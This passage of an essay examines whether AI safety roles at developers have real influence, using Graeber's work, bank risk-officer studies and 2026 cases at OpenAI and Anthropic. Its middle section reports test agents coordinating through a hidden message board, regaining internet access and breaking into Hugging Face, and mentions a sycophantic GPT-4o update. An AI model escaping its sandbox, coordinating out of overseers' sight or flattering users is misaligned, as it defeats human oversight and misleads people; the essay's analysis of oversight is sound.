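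### Three releases in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. That July the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the paper that a week had been enough to finish them but wasn't the best way to work. OpenAI denied cutting corners. Planning a party shows that executives expected a good result, but it doesn't prove that they would have ignored a bad one. Still, a week left little time to investigate anything odd, so d probably suffered as well as q.

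In April 2025 a finding did reach the people who could act on it. OpenAI was about to release an update to GPT-4o when some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with users, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI released the update, found that the model flattered people to an alarming degree, and began withdrawing it within days. In its own account that May, the company called the release the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block future launches even when test results were good. The testers' doubts did change the company's stated rules, but only after the public had encountered the problem.

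Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 and published its model card, a short report on performance and safety, about three weeks later. Early users couldn't consult the card before they started using the model. But the delay is weaker evidence than it first appears that safety findings failed to inform the release decision. Google described the release as experimental and said that it had already tested the model for safety, so its executives may have seen every result in time. The card's publication date can't establish whether they did.

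### What the Critical threshold changed for Astra

The events of August 2026 are easier to trace, because OpenAI had written a rule in advance and then published several accounts of how it applied the rule. Its Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. At that level, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security standards that a Critical model needs, according to the framework's text as quoted in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026).

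On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of test results and expert judgement. Within days, the testers' findings led OpenAI to pause any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and to begin monitoring everything the model did as an agent, which means carrying out tasks over many steps by itself.

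It is harder to say how much of what followed was due to that finding, because OpenAI was also dealing with a serious security incident from July, in which other models had broken into the company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gave both events as reasons for slowing down. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the pause to the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident, so the Critical finding shouldn't get credit for it.

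The finding did lead OpenAI to extend its monitoring. The company already required monitoring whenever it trained or tested its strongest models with tools, and once it had decided that Astra might be Critical, it required monitoring for every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models being monitored. It also applied its strictest security rules to Astra because of the possible Critical rating, and on August 18 a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to meet them. If OpenAI had wanted the rating only for show, it could have chosen less demanding measures.

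On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. It said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and that the safeguards were now good enough for release under the framework. In tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden help with hacking, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first. Astra launched on September 3, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported, four weeks after the first warning.

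Outsiders can't tell how many days the finding delayed the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the release timing was unclear when the warning came out, so there is no earlier date to compare with the actual one. It is also debatable whether OpenAI "halted" development, since some work on Astra continued throughout. The framework requires a halt only until the company has specified the right safeguards, and OpenAI could argue that it did so almost at once. OpenAI also wrote the standard, judged that it had met it, and announced partway through the process that it would revise the framework.

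Even on a sceptical reading, the testers' results changed how the company handled, monitored and released the model, so their work on Astra was not box-ticking.

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had given no public answer about the same threshold. In July, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the models behind the Hugging Face break-in seemed to have reached the Critical level already. Johnson acknowledged that the phrase "of all severity levels" was open to dispute. OpenAI did not answer questions about the rating and said it would publish a technical report after its review. The rating might have made little practical difference to the main model involved, which OpenAI had never meant to release and stopped running on July 25. But the episode shows a weakness in written thresholds, because the developer decides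 when to assess whether a model has crossed one. A real break-in did not lead to a published answer as quickly as a set of test scores did.

### Who saw the warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The models were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead they left messages for each other on an internal software service and got online. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates when its staff had seen signs of trouble.

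| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July 5 incident still did not know about the message board |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
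| July 5 | After the service failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Staff took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed known gaps; cyber tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff stopped the active ExploitGym tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The May warning did not get from the people who saw it to the people who could act on it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone who could have stopped the tests considered the observation in May.

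The June warning did reach people whose job was to respond. They worked out that the agents were using the service both to exchange messages and to move through the network, then advised letting the test run. The case fits Rae and Alexander's "neither blind nor safe" better than blindness, although the responders may not have grasped how dangerous the behaviour was. Eight days later, the leaders dealing with the failed service still didn't know about the message board that their own responders had identified.

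In July staff quickly repaired what they treated as a software fault, but they overlooked what the event revealed about the models. The cyber tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 the agents had regained internet access and built a new message board. The security staff's work had real effects, so it would be wrong to call their jobs "nominal". But nobody with authority asked why the models were communicating with each other at all.

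OpenAI also had a tool that might have caught the problem earlier. The company already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but it had not turned this monitoring on for these tests. When OpenAI later ran its current system over the records, it found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This result slightly overstates how well the tool would have worked at the time, because OpenAI had since improved it with hindsight. Still, the failure came at the second step in the path, where staff have a useful test and don't run it.

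The two documents that OpenAI published on August 26 describe the missed chances slightly differently. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying post says they "should have". No outsider has checked this part of the story. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, after the warnings of May, June 27 and July 5. Their investigation is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it provides no evidence of who ignored or misread the early signs.

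Since then OpenAI has promised clearer rules about when staff must pass on a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the test kept running because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, uncertainty is a reason to stop, which should raise q but also cause more needless pauses.

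Nobody can know whether stopping the test on June 27 would have prevented the breach. But the July 19 alert led staff to stop the tests the same day, and within a week OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the main model involved. The same company, with much the same monitoring staff, treated two alerts in opposite ways within a month, so those jobs shouldn't be judged from either date alone.

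### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic has the reverse problem: it changed its plans without a visible finding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. The delay runs for at least six weeks, from November to January, and is meant mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal the model.

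The plan changed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, and was moving more than 100 others. If a safety team's finding caused this, that finding was unusually effective.

But Amodei doesn't point to one. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei writes that Anthropic decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security "than we had at that time". He adds that the delay wasn't prompted by an incident or a credible concern about one. A test result could still have prompted it. Somebody at Anthropic must have compared the existing protections with the new standard and found them lacking, and that comparison is a finding in the sense used here.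 The passage doesn't mention a test, report or threshold, so an outsider can't tell who made the comparison or whether safety staff had been asking for a delay.

Some earlier events fit the timing of the delay. As late as August, Anthropic had said that its guardrails prevented the kinds of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. METR's assessment of that acceleration came a few weeks before the delay became public, as did Anthropic's announcement that it had met its own threshold. Amodei may have had all of this in mind. Anthropic also faced other pressures. It had just sold shares to the public for the first time, and a coalition of critics had declared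 it unsafe. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the delay was announced, so it did not obviously lose investors' goodwill.

When judging a safety role, a decision like this is weaker evidence than OpenAI's response to Astra, even though the delay may do more good. A chief executive can slow down out of general worry, and the next one can speed up again for an equally general reason. Former OpenAI employee Steven Adler made a similar point about earlier slowdowns when he told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic once had something closer to that, a commitment to pause training powerful models under certain conditions, but Axios reports that it has rolled the commitment back.

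Nolan reports that Anthropic could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If the company publishes the standard it applied and the results that met or missed it, outsiders will be able to follow a safety finding to the decision to start training. They will know no more about the role of its safety staff than they did in November if it announces only that it is satisfied.

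## Check what the role can command

Many safety findings change nothing because the people who produced them can't make anyone act on them. Chloe, one of Graeber's correspondents, was in that position as an academic dean at a prominent British university, appointed to provide "strategic leadership" to a troubled campus. The university gave her £20,000 for expenses, a full-time research fellow, and a personal assistant and a project officer who each worked three-quarters time. But she controlled no budget, had no seat among the university's leaders, and had no authority over the buildings or the timetable. She had only what someone once described to her as "the power of persuasion and influence". She wrote a strategy that reworded strategies the university had already agreed, and spent two years making up work for herself and her staff.

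Graeber counts Chloe as a taskmaster, because she invented work for other people, and partly as a flunky, because her superiors created the post for largely symbolic reasons. He doesn't call her a box ticker, but her account is still useful for judging a safety role because she explains what she lacked. The size of her staff would have made her look important, but in her view power in a university follows the money, and she couldn't reward or punish departments the way a dean who holds the budget can.

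Chloe later ran her old department, hated it and quit after six months. She concluded that she would probably have done harm as a dean with real power. Checking what a role can command shows whether its holder could change a decision, but not whether the change would be an improvement.

### Five powers to check

Chloe complained mostly about money and authority. A safety role at an AI developer also depends on computing power, which testers and researchers need to run experiments, and on seeing a model before executives decide what to do with it.

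| Power | What would settle it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Money and computing power | Monthly records of what the team received, including the type of chip and its priority in the queue | A pledge may refer to an old total, or arrive late and on old machines |
| Access to models before decisions | The date testers got the version that the company released, and the date of the decision | The team may have had early access to a different version, or too little time to use it |
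| Reporting line | Who sets the holder's pay, who can remove them, and how often they meet the board without the chief executive | A line on the organisation chart may be one that nobody uses |
| Power to delay or veto | The written rule, and the last time somebody used it | An unused veto may mean that teams fix problems early, or that nobody dares to use it |
| Protection for disagreement | The rules on dismissal and outside contact, exit agreements, and what happened to the last person who objected | Silence may mean that staff agree, or that they are afraid |

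In the formula for a test's value, computing power and access mainly raise d, the chance of finding a flaw. The other powers mainly raise q, the chance that the developer acts. Few safety jobs need all five. For example, an alignment researcher doesn't need a veto if the engineers adopt their training method, but a capability tester needs to be able to reach somebody who has one.

A candidate could cover several rows with one interview question by asking what would happen if she concluded, two days before a launch, that the model was unsafe and her manager disagreed. A good answer would name the next person she could go to and say what that person could do.

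### Risk officers at banks

Banks provide the nearest thing to a test of whether such powers matter, because they employ risk officers to restrain colleagues who earn money by taking risks. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared how 372 American banks were organised in 2006 with how they performed from July 2007 to December 2008. Putting the chief risk officer on the executive board made no measurable difference to shareholders' returns.

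The reporting line seemed to matter more. In a smaller sample of 85 mostly larger banks, returns were about 24 percentage points higher where the risk officer reported to the board, after adjustment for size, capital and other features. Returns were about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive. Both comparisons are with banks that had neither arrangement. But only seven of the 85 banks had an officer reporting to the board and only six had one reporting to the chief executive, so a few unusual banks could account for much of the result.

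Aebi and colleagues also found that having a dedicated risk committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, while each meeting the committee held in 2006 was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On those estimates, a committee had to meet six or seven times a year to offset the lower returns, but the average committee met four times. The arithmetic shouldn't be taken too literally, but it is a reason to ask how often a safety committee meets.

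Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured standing more broadly. They studied 72 large American bank holding companies, which together held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they built an index from six facts:

- whether the company had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives
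- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average.

They compared this index with each company's "tail risk" the following year, meaning the average fall in its shares on the worst 5 per cent of trading days. The typical figure was 4.7 per cent. Depending on the statistical model, a company one standard deviation higher on the index had tail risk between 5.4 and 13.2 per cent lower, which would reduce a 4.7 per cent fall to between 4.4 and 4.1 per cent. The effect is modest on an ordinary bad day, but companies with a high index before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

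Ellul and Yerramilli tested this against an alternative much like Graeber's account, in which a bank hires risk managers only to satisfy its regulators and leaves the real power with its traders and executives. Their results count against that alternative as a description of banks in general. They are weaker evidence that a powerful risk officer makes a bank safer, because a cautious bank may both avoid risk and pay its risk officer well. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by comparing each bank with itself over time. They concluded that changing attitudes to risk could not explain the whole pattern, but acknowledged that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

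A law that forced banks to create such posts allows a cleaner test. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above the $10 billion line with banks just below it. The researchers summarised a later version in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). Of 120 statistical tests, 3 per cent showed significantly lower risk after the change, which chance alone could produce. Another 14 per cent showed significantly higher risk, and the rest showed no significant effect.

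One way to reconcile these studies is that a risk officer helps only if the officer has enough standing in the bank. Balasubramanyan and colleagues favour something like this, since they say their findings complement Ellul and Yerramilli's. But the law also required the new risk officers to report directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee, so if a good reporting line were enough, some benefit should have appeared. The researchers could not verify from public documents that the officers did report this way, so the law may have changed the organisation chart without changing whom the officers actually talked to. They also cite a study by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin in which banks that hired a chief risk officer went on to use more derivatives, perhaps because having the officer made executives feel entitled to take more risk.

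JPMorgan Chase had both a board risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion on a trading strategy in 2012 (Bank Director, *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?*, 2012). An AI developer with a safety committee and a head of safety has the same formal structure.

The results apply only partly to AI developers. Share prices record the market's view of a bank every day, but nobody has a daily measure of how close a model came to causing a disaster. The studies also mostly measure losses to the bank and its shareholders. A board might support a risk officer who protects the share price and ignore a safety officer whose warning concerns people outside the company. Aebi and colleagues also caution that strong risk control may reduce a bank's performance in normal times. Similarly, a safety team that used its powers well could look like a needless expense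 for years.

### What changed when somebody was in charge

Diversity programmes provide evidence about a weaker power, the job of watching whether anything changes. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) combined federal workforce records from 708 private American workplaces, covering 1971 to 2002, with a survey of when each workplace adopted which programme. It then estimated how the make-up of management changed after each adoption, allowing for fixed differences between workplaces and for changes in law, labour supply and the economy.

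| What the employer adopted | White women in management | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +13.9% | +29.8% | +10.0% |
| Diversity staff | +8.9% | +14.3% | +14.3% |
| Diversity training | no change | −5.9% | +4.5% (not significant) |
| Diversity ratings for managers | +5.0% (not significant) | no change | −8.3% |

These changes are relative to small starting numbers. The 29.8 per cent rise for black women took their share of managers from about 1.4 to 1.8 per cent. Still, a committee or a dedicated member of staff was followed by gains for all three groups, whereas training was not. White women also did better after training where somebody was responsible for results. Kalev and colleagues argue that managers facing production quotas and financial targets tend to neglect a goal that everyone shares but nobody has as their main responsibility, which is a form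 of decoupling.

This complicates Chloe's view that persuasion counts for little. The study recorded whether a committee or post existed, but not whether it had a budget or a veto, and many of the diversity staff may have had little beyond access to information and a duty to report it. They did have the advantage that anyone could count managers each year to see whether the numbers had changed. Safety staff at a developer can count unfixed flaws or overdue tests, but those figures are further from the outcome that matters. Employers also chose when to create these posts, and some may have done so because they already meant to change. The researchers ran several checks for this and got similar results.

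Outside inspection also seemed to help. White women and black men made gains after federal reviews of whether employers were practising affirmative action, as their federal contracts required. Signing a contract was not followed by gains in itself. If the same holds for AI, a safety officer will have more influence in a company that expects outside inspection.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

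Computing power is the easiest of the five powers to measure. In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over the following four years. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, the team received only about 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware.

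The comparison depends on which total the 1 to 2 per cent refers to, and Tech Brew doesn't specify. OpenAI pledged a share of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. If its computing power later tripled, the same quantity would be less than 7 per cent of the new total. If the 1 to 2 per cent was a share of everything OpenAI had at a later date, growth alone could explain the shortfall only if the total had grown at least tenfold. Growth on that scale is unlikely, because OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, about ten months after announcing it. The company could also have planned to provide most of the computing power late in the four years, but the team didn't last long enough to tell.

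Jan Leike, who led the team with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month. He wrote in a thread of posts that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). His remark about computing power fits the New Yorker's figure but doesn't confirm it.

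The shortfall alone doesn't make the team's jobs nominal, because a small amount of computing power can still support research that somebody uses. But OpenAI had publicly claimed to be devoting a fifth of a scarce resource to the problem, and anyone who used that claim to measure its effort would have been badly wrong. A candidate who hears a similar promise should ask what total the percentage is based on, when the computing power will arrive, and who can take it back when a product team needs it.

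### Who can stop a release

On paper, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest power on the list. In September 2024, the company announced that this committee of directors would receive briefings on safety tests before major releases and could delay a release until the committee's concerns were addressed. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California kept the committee under the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee could demand safeguards or halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, could attend the for-profit company's board meetings but could not be a board member.

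That gives the committee a legal footing and some distance from the people who profit from a launch. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release or required changes, because its proceedings are confidential. Its members are part-time directors who depend on staff to tell them what is wrong. Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. A tester's warning could therefore pass through several people before it reached anyone who could overrule the chief executive.

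Anthropic gave more power to one executive, the "responsible scaling officer". Under the version of its scaling policy that took effect in October 2024, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether the safeguards were good enough to go ahead. Before proceeding, they had to share their decision, the evidence and any internal objections with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has since replaced that version, so a candidate should check the current text. Anthropic has chosen co-founders as the officer. A co-founder probably finds it easier to contradict the chief executive than a hired officer does, but also has more to lose if the company falls behind.

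Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 called for company councils, such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, to approve the response when a model reaches a warning level. This gives the councils more power than an advisory role would, but the framework did not give anyone outside the company a vote.

Meta said in its framework, also from February 2025, that it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. It left that judgement to "senior-level decision-makers", a phrase that doesn't show whether any of them works mainly on safety. xAI said in its August 2025 framework that it intended to name a "risk owner" for each main area, such as weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Naming an owner meets the condition that Kalev and colleagues found useful, but the title doesn't come with any specific power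 to stop a release.

All of these are published texts, which companies revise often, and they describe who is allowed to decide, not who actually does. The best evidence that a veto is real is a case in which somebody used it against the wishes of the people running the product. OpenAI's handling of Astra shows that its rules could slow a model down, but not whether the committee, the advisory group or the executives themselves insisted on it.

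### The case for moving safety staff closer to the product

A separate safety department can end up like Chloe's, with its own staff and no effect on anyone else. In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety organisation into its research division, and Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety, was leaving. According to the technology news site TNW, OpenAI said it made the move so that safety would have a "more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

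Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can see problems while changes are still easy to make, and they learn the launch date when the team sets it. A safety specialist who writes part of the training data changes the product directly, much as Runway's policy manager does with her instructions to the moderation model. In the formula, integration could raise both d and q.

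The arrangement also puts safety staff under managers who want to ship the model. The study of banks by Aebi and colleagues gives some reason to worry about a risk officer whose boss is responsible for growth, though that result rests on very few banks. Kalev and colleagues point to another danger, which is that when many product teams share responsibility for safety, each may assume that another is watching the whole.

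OpenAI's next change raised this question. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had broken up the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and assigned areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. In an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety".

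Much of that dispute is over the word "disbanded". In both accounts, senior people are responsible for separate risks. OpenAI's account adds that they share a manager, which would answer some of the worry about scattered responsibility. Having Jain in that position doesn't settle whom she reports to, or whether she can take a disagreement with the head of research to the board. The Astra testers produced their warning in the same month, so the change did not stop the work from having an effect.

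A company can also combine the two approaches by placing specialists in product teams while a separate safety executive sets their pay and hears their objections. This costs more and can leave people with two bosses who want different things, but a tester who sits beside the engineers can disagree with them without needing permission from the engineers' manager. OpenAI dissolved some teams outright, but what later happened to their work is better evidence about removing teams than about reporting lines.

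### The dismissals of October 2026

A safety researcher with money, access and a direct line to the board can still lose all three at once by being fired. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three then gave their side in a letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The letter is undated, but it places the dismissals in the previous week and calls a September promise "last month's", so they wrote it in October.

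OpenAI fired three safety researchers and called the matter a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). The company said an investigation had found that the three broke policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The letter gives a different explanation for each person. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and the three write that the company was developing its policies for that work as it went along. The Associated Press reports that Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. According to the letter,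 he discussed this work with board members and top executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

Wang's case concerns an executive's email, which she had permission to use for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked for that access to end when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to remove it. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking information to a news outlet about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

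These accounts can't both be complete, and outsiders can't settle which is right. The written rules in force at the time would help, as would the messages in which managers approved or refused each contact. Even then, the answer might differ among the three, because misusing an executive's inbox and telling an evaluator too much are separate accusations. According to the letter, policies were still taking shape. That favours either side less than it may seem to, because unclear rules make honest mistakes more likely and also make it easier for a company to call ordinary conduct a breach.

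OpenAI had faced a similar dispute before. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, by Woo and Palazzolo, reported that in 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on a safety team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on safety, for allegedly leaking information. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on risk, and that the communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what they could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

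The three researchers' jobs still don't look like Chloe's. If the letter is right, they had access to METR, executives and board members, and Korbak had helped write the company's safety strategy. But they lacked a secure rule about how far they could use that access. Even when a company dismisses someone for a real breach, the dismissal can make colleagues less willing to call an outside evaluator. The remaining staff then have the same formal powers but use fewer of them.

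The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. It also asks the company to keep chief executive Sam Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Before accepting a safety job there, a candidate could reasonably ask to see the rules on outside contact and ask who would decide whether she had broken them.

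## Weigh what the people in the role say about it

Written rules show what a safety researcher is allowed to do, but she often knows what happened when she tried to do it. Graeber would ask her first, and his definition includes her own opinion of the job. Her answer is good evidence on some points but not others. Much of what former staff of AI developers have said in public describes something other than box-ticking.

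### Why Graeber asks the worker

Graeber makes the worker's belief part of the definition because he thinks observers have no better way to judge whether a job is pointless. He argues that work can have a social value that differs from its market price, but that nobody has found an adequate way to measure it. He assumes that whether a job is pointless doesn't depend on what the worker believes, and that the worker is usually right about it. If believing a job was pointless made it so, the same job could switch between pointless and useful as the worker's mood changed.

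Graeber also thinks workers see more than their bosses. An office worker who spends 80 per cent of her time making cat memes knows it, while her supervisor may have no idea, and the higher managers rise, the more reason people have to hide things from them. He concedes that junior staff miss parts of the larger picture, but in his experience somebody takes them aside within a year or two and tells them the company's secrets.

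Graeber trusts the individual worker about whether her work does anything at all, but trusts the general opinion of people in the industry about whether what it does has any value. Otherwise, he says, if thirty legal aides in one office did identical work and twenty-nine thought it pointless, we would have to say that those twenty-nine had bullshit jobs and the one true believer did not.

Whether anyone acted on an AI safety tester's report is a factual question, while whether such tests make AI safer is a question for testers in general. Their opinion of their own work is worth less than legal aides' opinion of theirs. Many safety researchers chose the field because they already believed in it, so in a poll they would probably favour the work whatever it achieved.

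The tester may not know the answer to the factual question either. Graeber says that managers sometimes divide up tasks so that workers can't see how their efforts fit together, and that banks do this often. Workers in that position tend to assume that their jobs are useful without knowing how. OpenAI has some of the same conditions. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, written in mid-2025, an engineer who had just left called it a very secretive place, where he couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on and message channels had different permissions. A tester in such a company might never learn what executives did with her scores. If Graeber is right about bank staff, she would probably overestimate how useful her work was.

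Graeber accepts that people can be wrong about their own jobs. He spends little time on such cases because his main subject is how secretly believing that their work is useless affects people. But one of his box tickers, Eric, is an example of how someone can be wrong at first. A design firm with seven offices hired Eric, a 21-year-old history graduate with no IT experience, to run a system for sharing work between the offices. One partner had insisted on the project. The others pretended to agree and then did everything they could to make it fail, while the staff suspected that the system was spying on them. Eric took a few months to realise that he had almost nothing to do on most days, so he could have described his job honestly in his first week and been wrong.

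Only business owners and others who hire and fire told Graeber with real hostility that pointless jobs don't exist. He doesn't consider their own jobs pointless, because their decisions change things, but he thinks they don't see the pointless jobs they create. On this view, the executive who set up a safety team is a poor judge of its usefulness. This conveniently lets Graeber discount the people most likely to contradict him. An executive at an AI developer may also be the only person who knows why a launch date moved, and whether the safety team had anything to do with it.

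### How many people call their own jobs useless

Graeber took his numbers from two polls. In 2015, the polling company YouGov asked roughly 850 British workers whether their jobs made "a meaningful contribution to the world". Half said yes, 37 per cent said no and 13 per cent weren't sure. Men said no more often than women, by 42 to 32 per cent. Graeber had expected about 20 per cent of workers to say no. A later Dutch poll by the firm Schouten & Nelissen put the figure at 40 per cent.

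Graeber also counted the cleaners, guards and technicians who support pointless work. If a share s of all jobs is pointless, and the same share of the remaining jobs exists to support them, the total is s + s(1 − s). Graeber uses s = 0.37 and concludes that "slightly over 50 percent" of labour is pointless, although his figures give 60 per cent. The total depends heavily on s, and would be about 15 per cent if s were 0.08.

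Larger surveys support a number closer to 0.08. *Socially Useless Jobs* (Robert Dur and Max van Lent, 2019) analysed an international survey repeated four times between 1989 and 2015. *Alienation Is Not "Bullshit"* (Magdalena Soffia, Alex Wood and Brendan Burchell, 2022) used the European Working Conditions Survey, and *"Bullshit" After All?* (Simon Walo, 2023) used an American survey.

| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
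|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | About 850 British workers, 2015 | Whether the job makes a meaningful contribution to the world | 37% no, 13% unsure |
| Dur and van Lent | About 100,000 workers in 47 countries | Whether they agree that their job is useful to society | 8% disagreed, 17% were doubtful |
| Soffia and colleagues | Tens of thousands of European workers in each round | How often they feel they are doing useful work | 4.8% rarely or never in 2015, down from 7.8% in 2005 |
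| Walo | 1,811 American workers, 2015 | How often they feel they do useful work and have a positive impact on the community and society | 19% rarely or never |

The wording probably explains part of the gap. Someone who repairs billing software may feel useful every day and still hesitate to say they contribute to the world. YouGov's only middle answer was also to be unsure. But even if we count everyone who did not say yes, the figure is 50 per cent for YouGov and 25 per cent for Dur and van Lent.

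Graeber's claim that such jobs are multiplying also lacks support. Dur and van Lent found no trend over time, and Soffia and colleagues found a fall. The evidence for his account of the causes is mixed. He assumed that almost no street cleaners would call their work meaningless, but Soffia and colleagues found that cleaners and refuse workers felt useless more often than many of the office staff he had in mind. They attributed much of this feeling to bad management, such as disrespectful bosses and jobs that leave no room for workers' own ideas. Walo then showed that the type of job still mattered after he adjusted for working conditions. People in finance and sales were more than twice as likely as other workers to call their jobs socially useless, which is roughly what Graeber would have predicted.

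None of these surveys can be used to estimate what share of AI safety jobs are nominal. They didn't single out safety staff, and a worker can find her job useless even if her employer has made no false claim about it. But they are a reason to be cautious when a tester says her work is pointless. She may mean that nobody uses it or that her manager treats her badly, and an interviewer would need to ask about particular events to find out which.

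### What ethics staff told interviewers

Researchers can learn about those events through interviews. The closest studies are of people who work on ethics and "responsible AI" at technology companies, a group that is broader and has existed longer than the staff who test frontier models for catastrophic risks.

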